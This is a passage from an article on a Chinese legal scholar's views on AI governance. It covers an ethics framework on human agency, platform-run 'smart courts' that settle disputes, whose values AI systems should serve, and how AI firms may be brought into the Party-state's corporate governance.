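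The framework is more definite about agency than Guo was. It describes human agency as the capacity to choose truth and good, not just to complete tasks. An AI agent that buys groceries or trades currencies would not have agency in this sense, however well it performs. The framework also calls for protecting the kinds of decisions that only a human conscience should make. Lawmakers could do this by listing decisions that no one may delegate to a machine, a different approach from working out liability after the machine has decided.

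Other parts of the framework would be harder to turn into law. Under "embodiment", it includes a call for policies on AI in healthcare and education that protect human presence. An official could turn this into a rule that patients may always ask for a human doctor. Under "love", it includes a warning that AI can simulate companionship but can't replace real relationships. It is hard to imagine an enforceable rule on this beyond warnings and age limits.

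DELTA is also openly Christian and grounds human dignity in the belief that God made people in his image. Guo didn't say whether he shares that belief or thinks the conclusions hold without it, and a framework for Chinese law would need another basis. Shen's criticism that engineers can't tell what to do with ethical norms applies even more strongly here. A company can test whether its product leaks data, but there is no agreed test for whether the product helps people flourish.

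### Private platforms that settle disputes

AI also affects who applies the law. Guo noted that China was already experimenting with "smart courts" for online disputes in 2017 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. Beijing set up its Internet Court, and Alibaba ran a pilot programme that he said processed more than 90% of small-claims disputes. He presumably meant disputes on Alibaba's own platforms.

Guo expects AI to become more integrated into legal work and worries about how that would affect legal authority. Software can screen cases, propose decisions or resolve routine disputes by itself. If software resolves most small disputes, he asked, is law still mainly in public courts that apply rules anyone can know, or is it moving into private platforms and opaque algorithms? A buyer with a faulty kettle may welcome a decision within minutes. But the platform earns money from sellers, writes the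 rules and trains the system that applies them, and a buyer who loses may never learn why.

These concerns make his call for accountability somewhat more specific. A public court publishes its reasons, and a higher court can correct its decisions. A platform that takes over part of a court's work could likewise be required to explain its decisions and allow appeals to a judge. Guo raised the problem as one of legitimacy and transparency but did not propose these or any other remedies.

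### Whose values, and how the Party-state fits in

Guo called value alignment a central problem as AI spreads through finance, social media, public administration and security. Value alignment means making an AI system act on intended values, and researchers often treat it as a technical matter. Guo asked whose values will guide systems whose decisions or recommendations affect millions of people.

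The 2018 white paper that Guo helped to write based its answer on the morals of "most humans", but by 2025 he left the question open. China's content rules for public chatbots answer part of it, but many choices remain. When a model advises on loans or welfare, for example, efficiency has to be weighed against the needs of people who fit the usual pattern poorly. Guo, who has a background in disability law, listed three new responsibilities for companies: protecting vulnerable groups from automated harm, managing large-scale algorithmic risks and taking part in AI governance across borders.

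How companies carry out these duties will depend partly on their relationship with the Party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government together. Guo bases his account of this relationship on his research on state-owned enterprises. He thinks China's company reforms were a political project in which the central government negotiated with local governments, Party bodies and other state actors over who would control assets and decisions. In his view, this process was meant to produce firms with both a board and a powerful Party committee. Many observers instead saw the reforms as an incomplete copy of Western ones and strong Party committees inside firms as an anomaly.

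AI complicates this arrangement. State-owned enterprises have historically dominated the most strategically important sectors, such as energy, banking and telecommunications, but many leading AI firms are private or nearly so, even if they keep close ties to the state. Guo thinks AI is becoming a kind of general infrastructure, like electricity or the internet, so he expects the next turning point in Chinese corporate governance to involve bringing these firms into the Party-state's long-term strategy "without stifling innovation". The firms would need structures that satisfy both the market and the Party-state.

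He didn't predict what those structures would be. The state could buy shares, place Party committees closer to management, or rely on contracts and regulation. Each option would give a company a different degree of freedom to refuse a harmful project.

Guo's work on company law also suggests caution in reading any future AI statute. He said that China's corporate code looks very much like that of Delaware, the US state whose law governs many large American companies, but that its underlying logic is very different. A Chinese AI law could likewise borrow terms such as "risk-based" regulation or "accountability" from foreign models and use them for a different purpose. Accountability might mean that a citizen can sue a company, or that the company must answer to a ministry. The right to sue would help someone harmed by an AI system much more.
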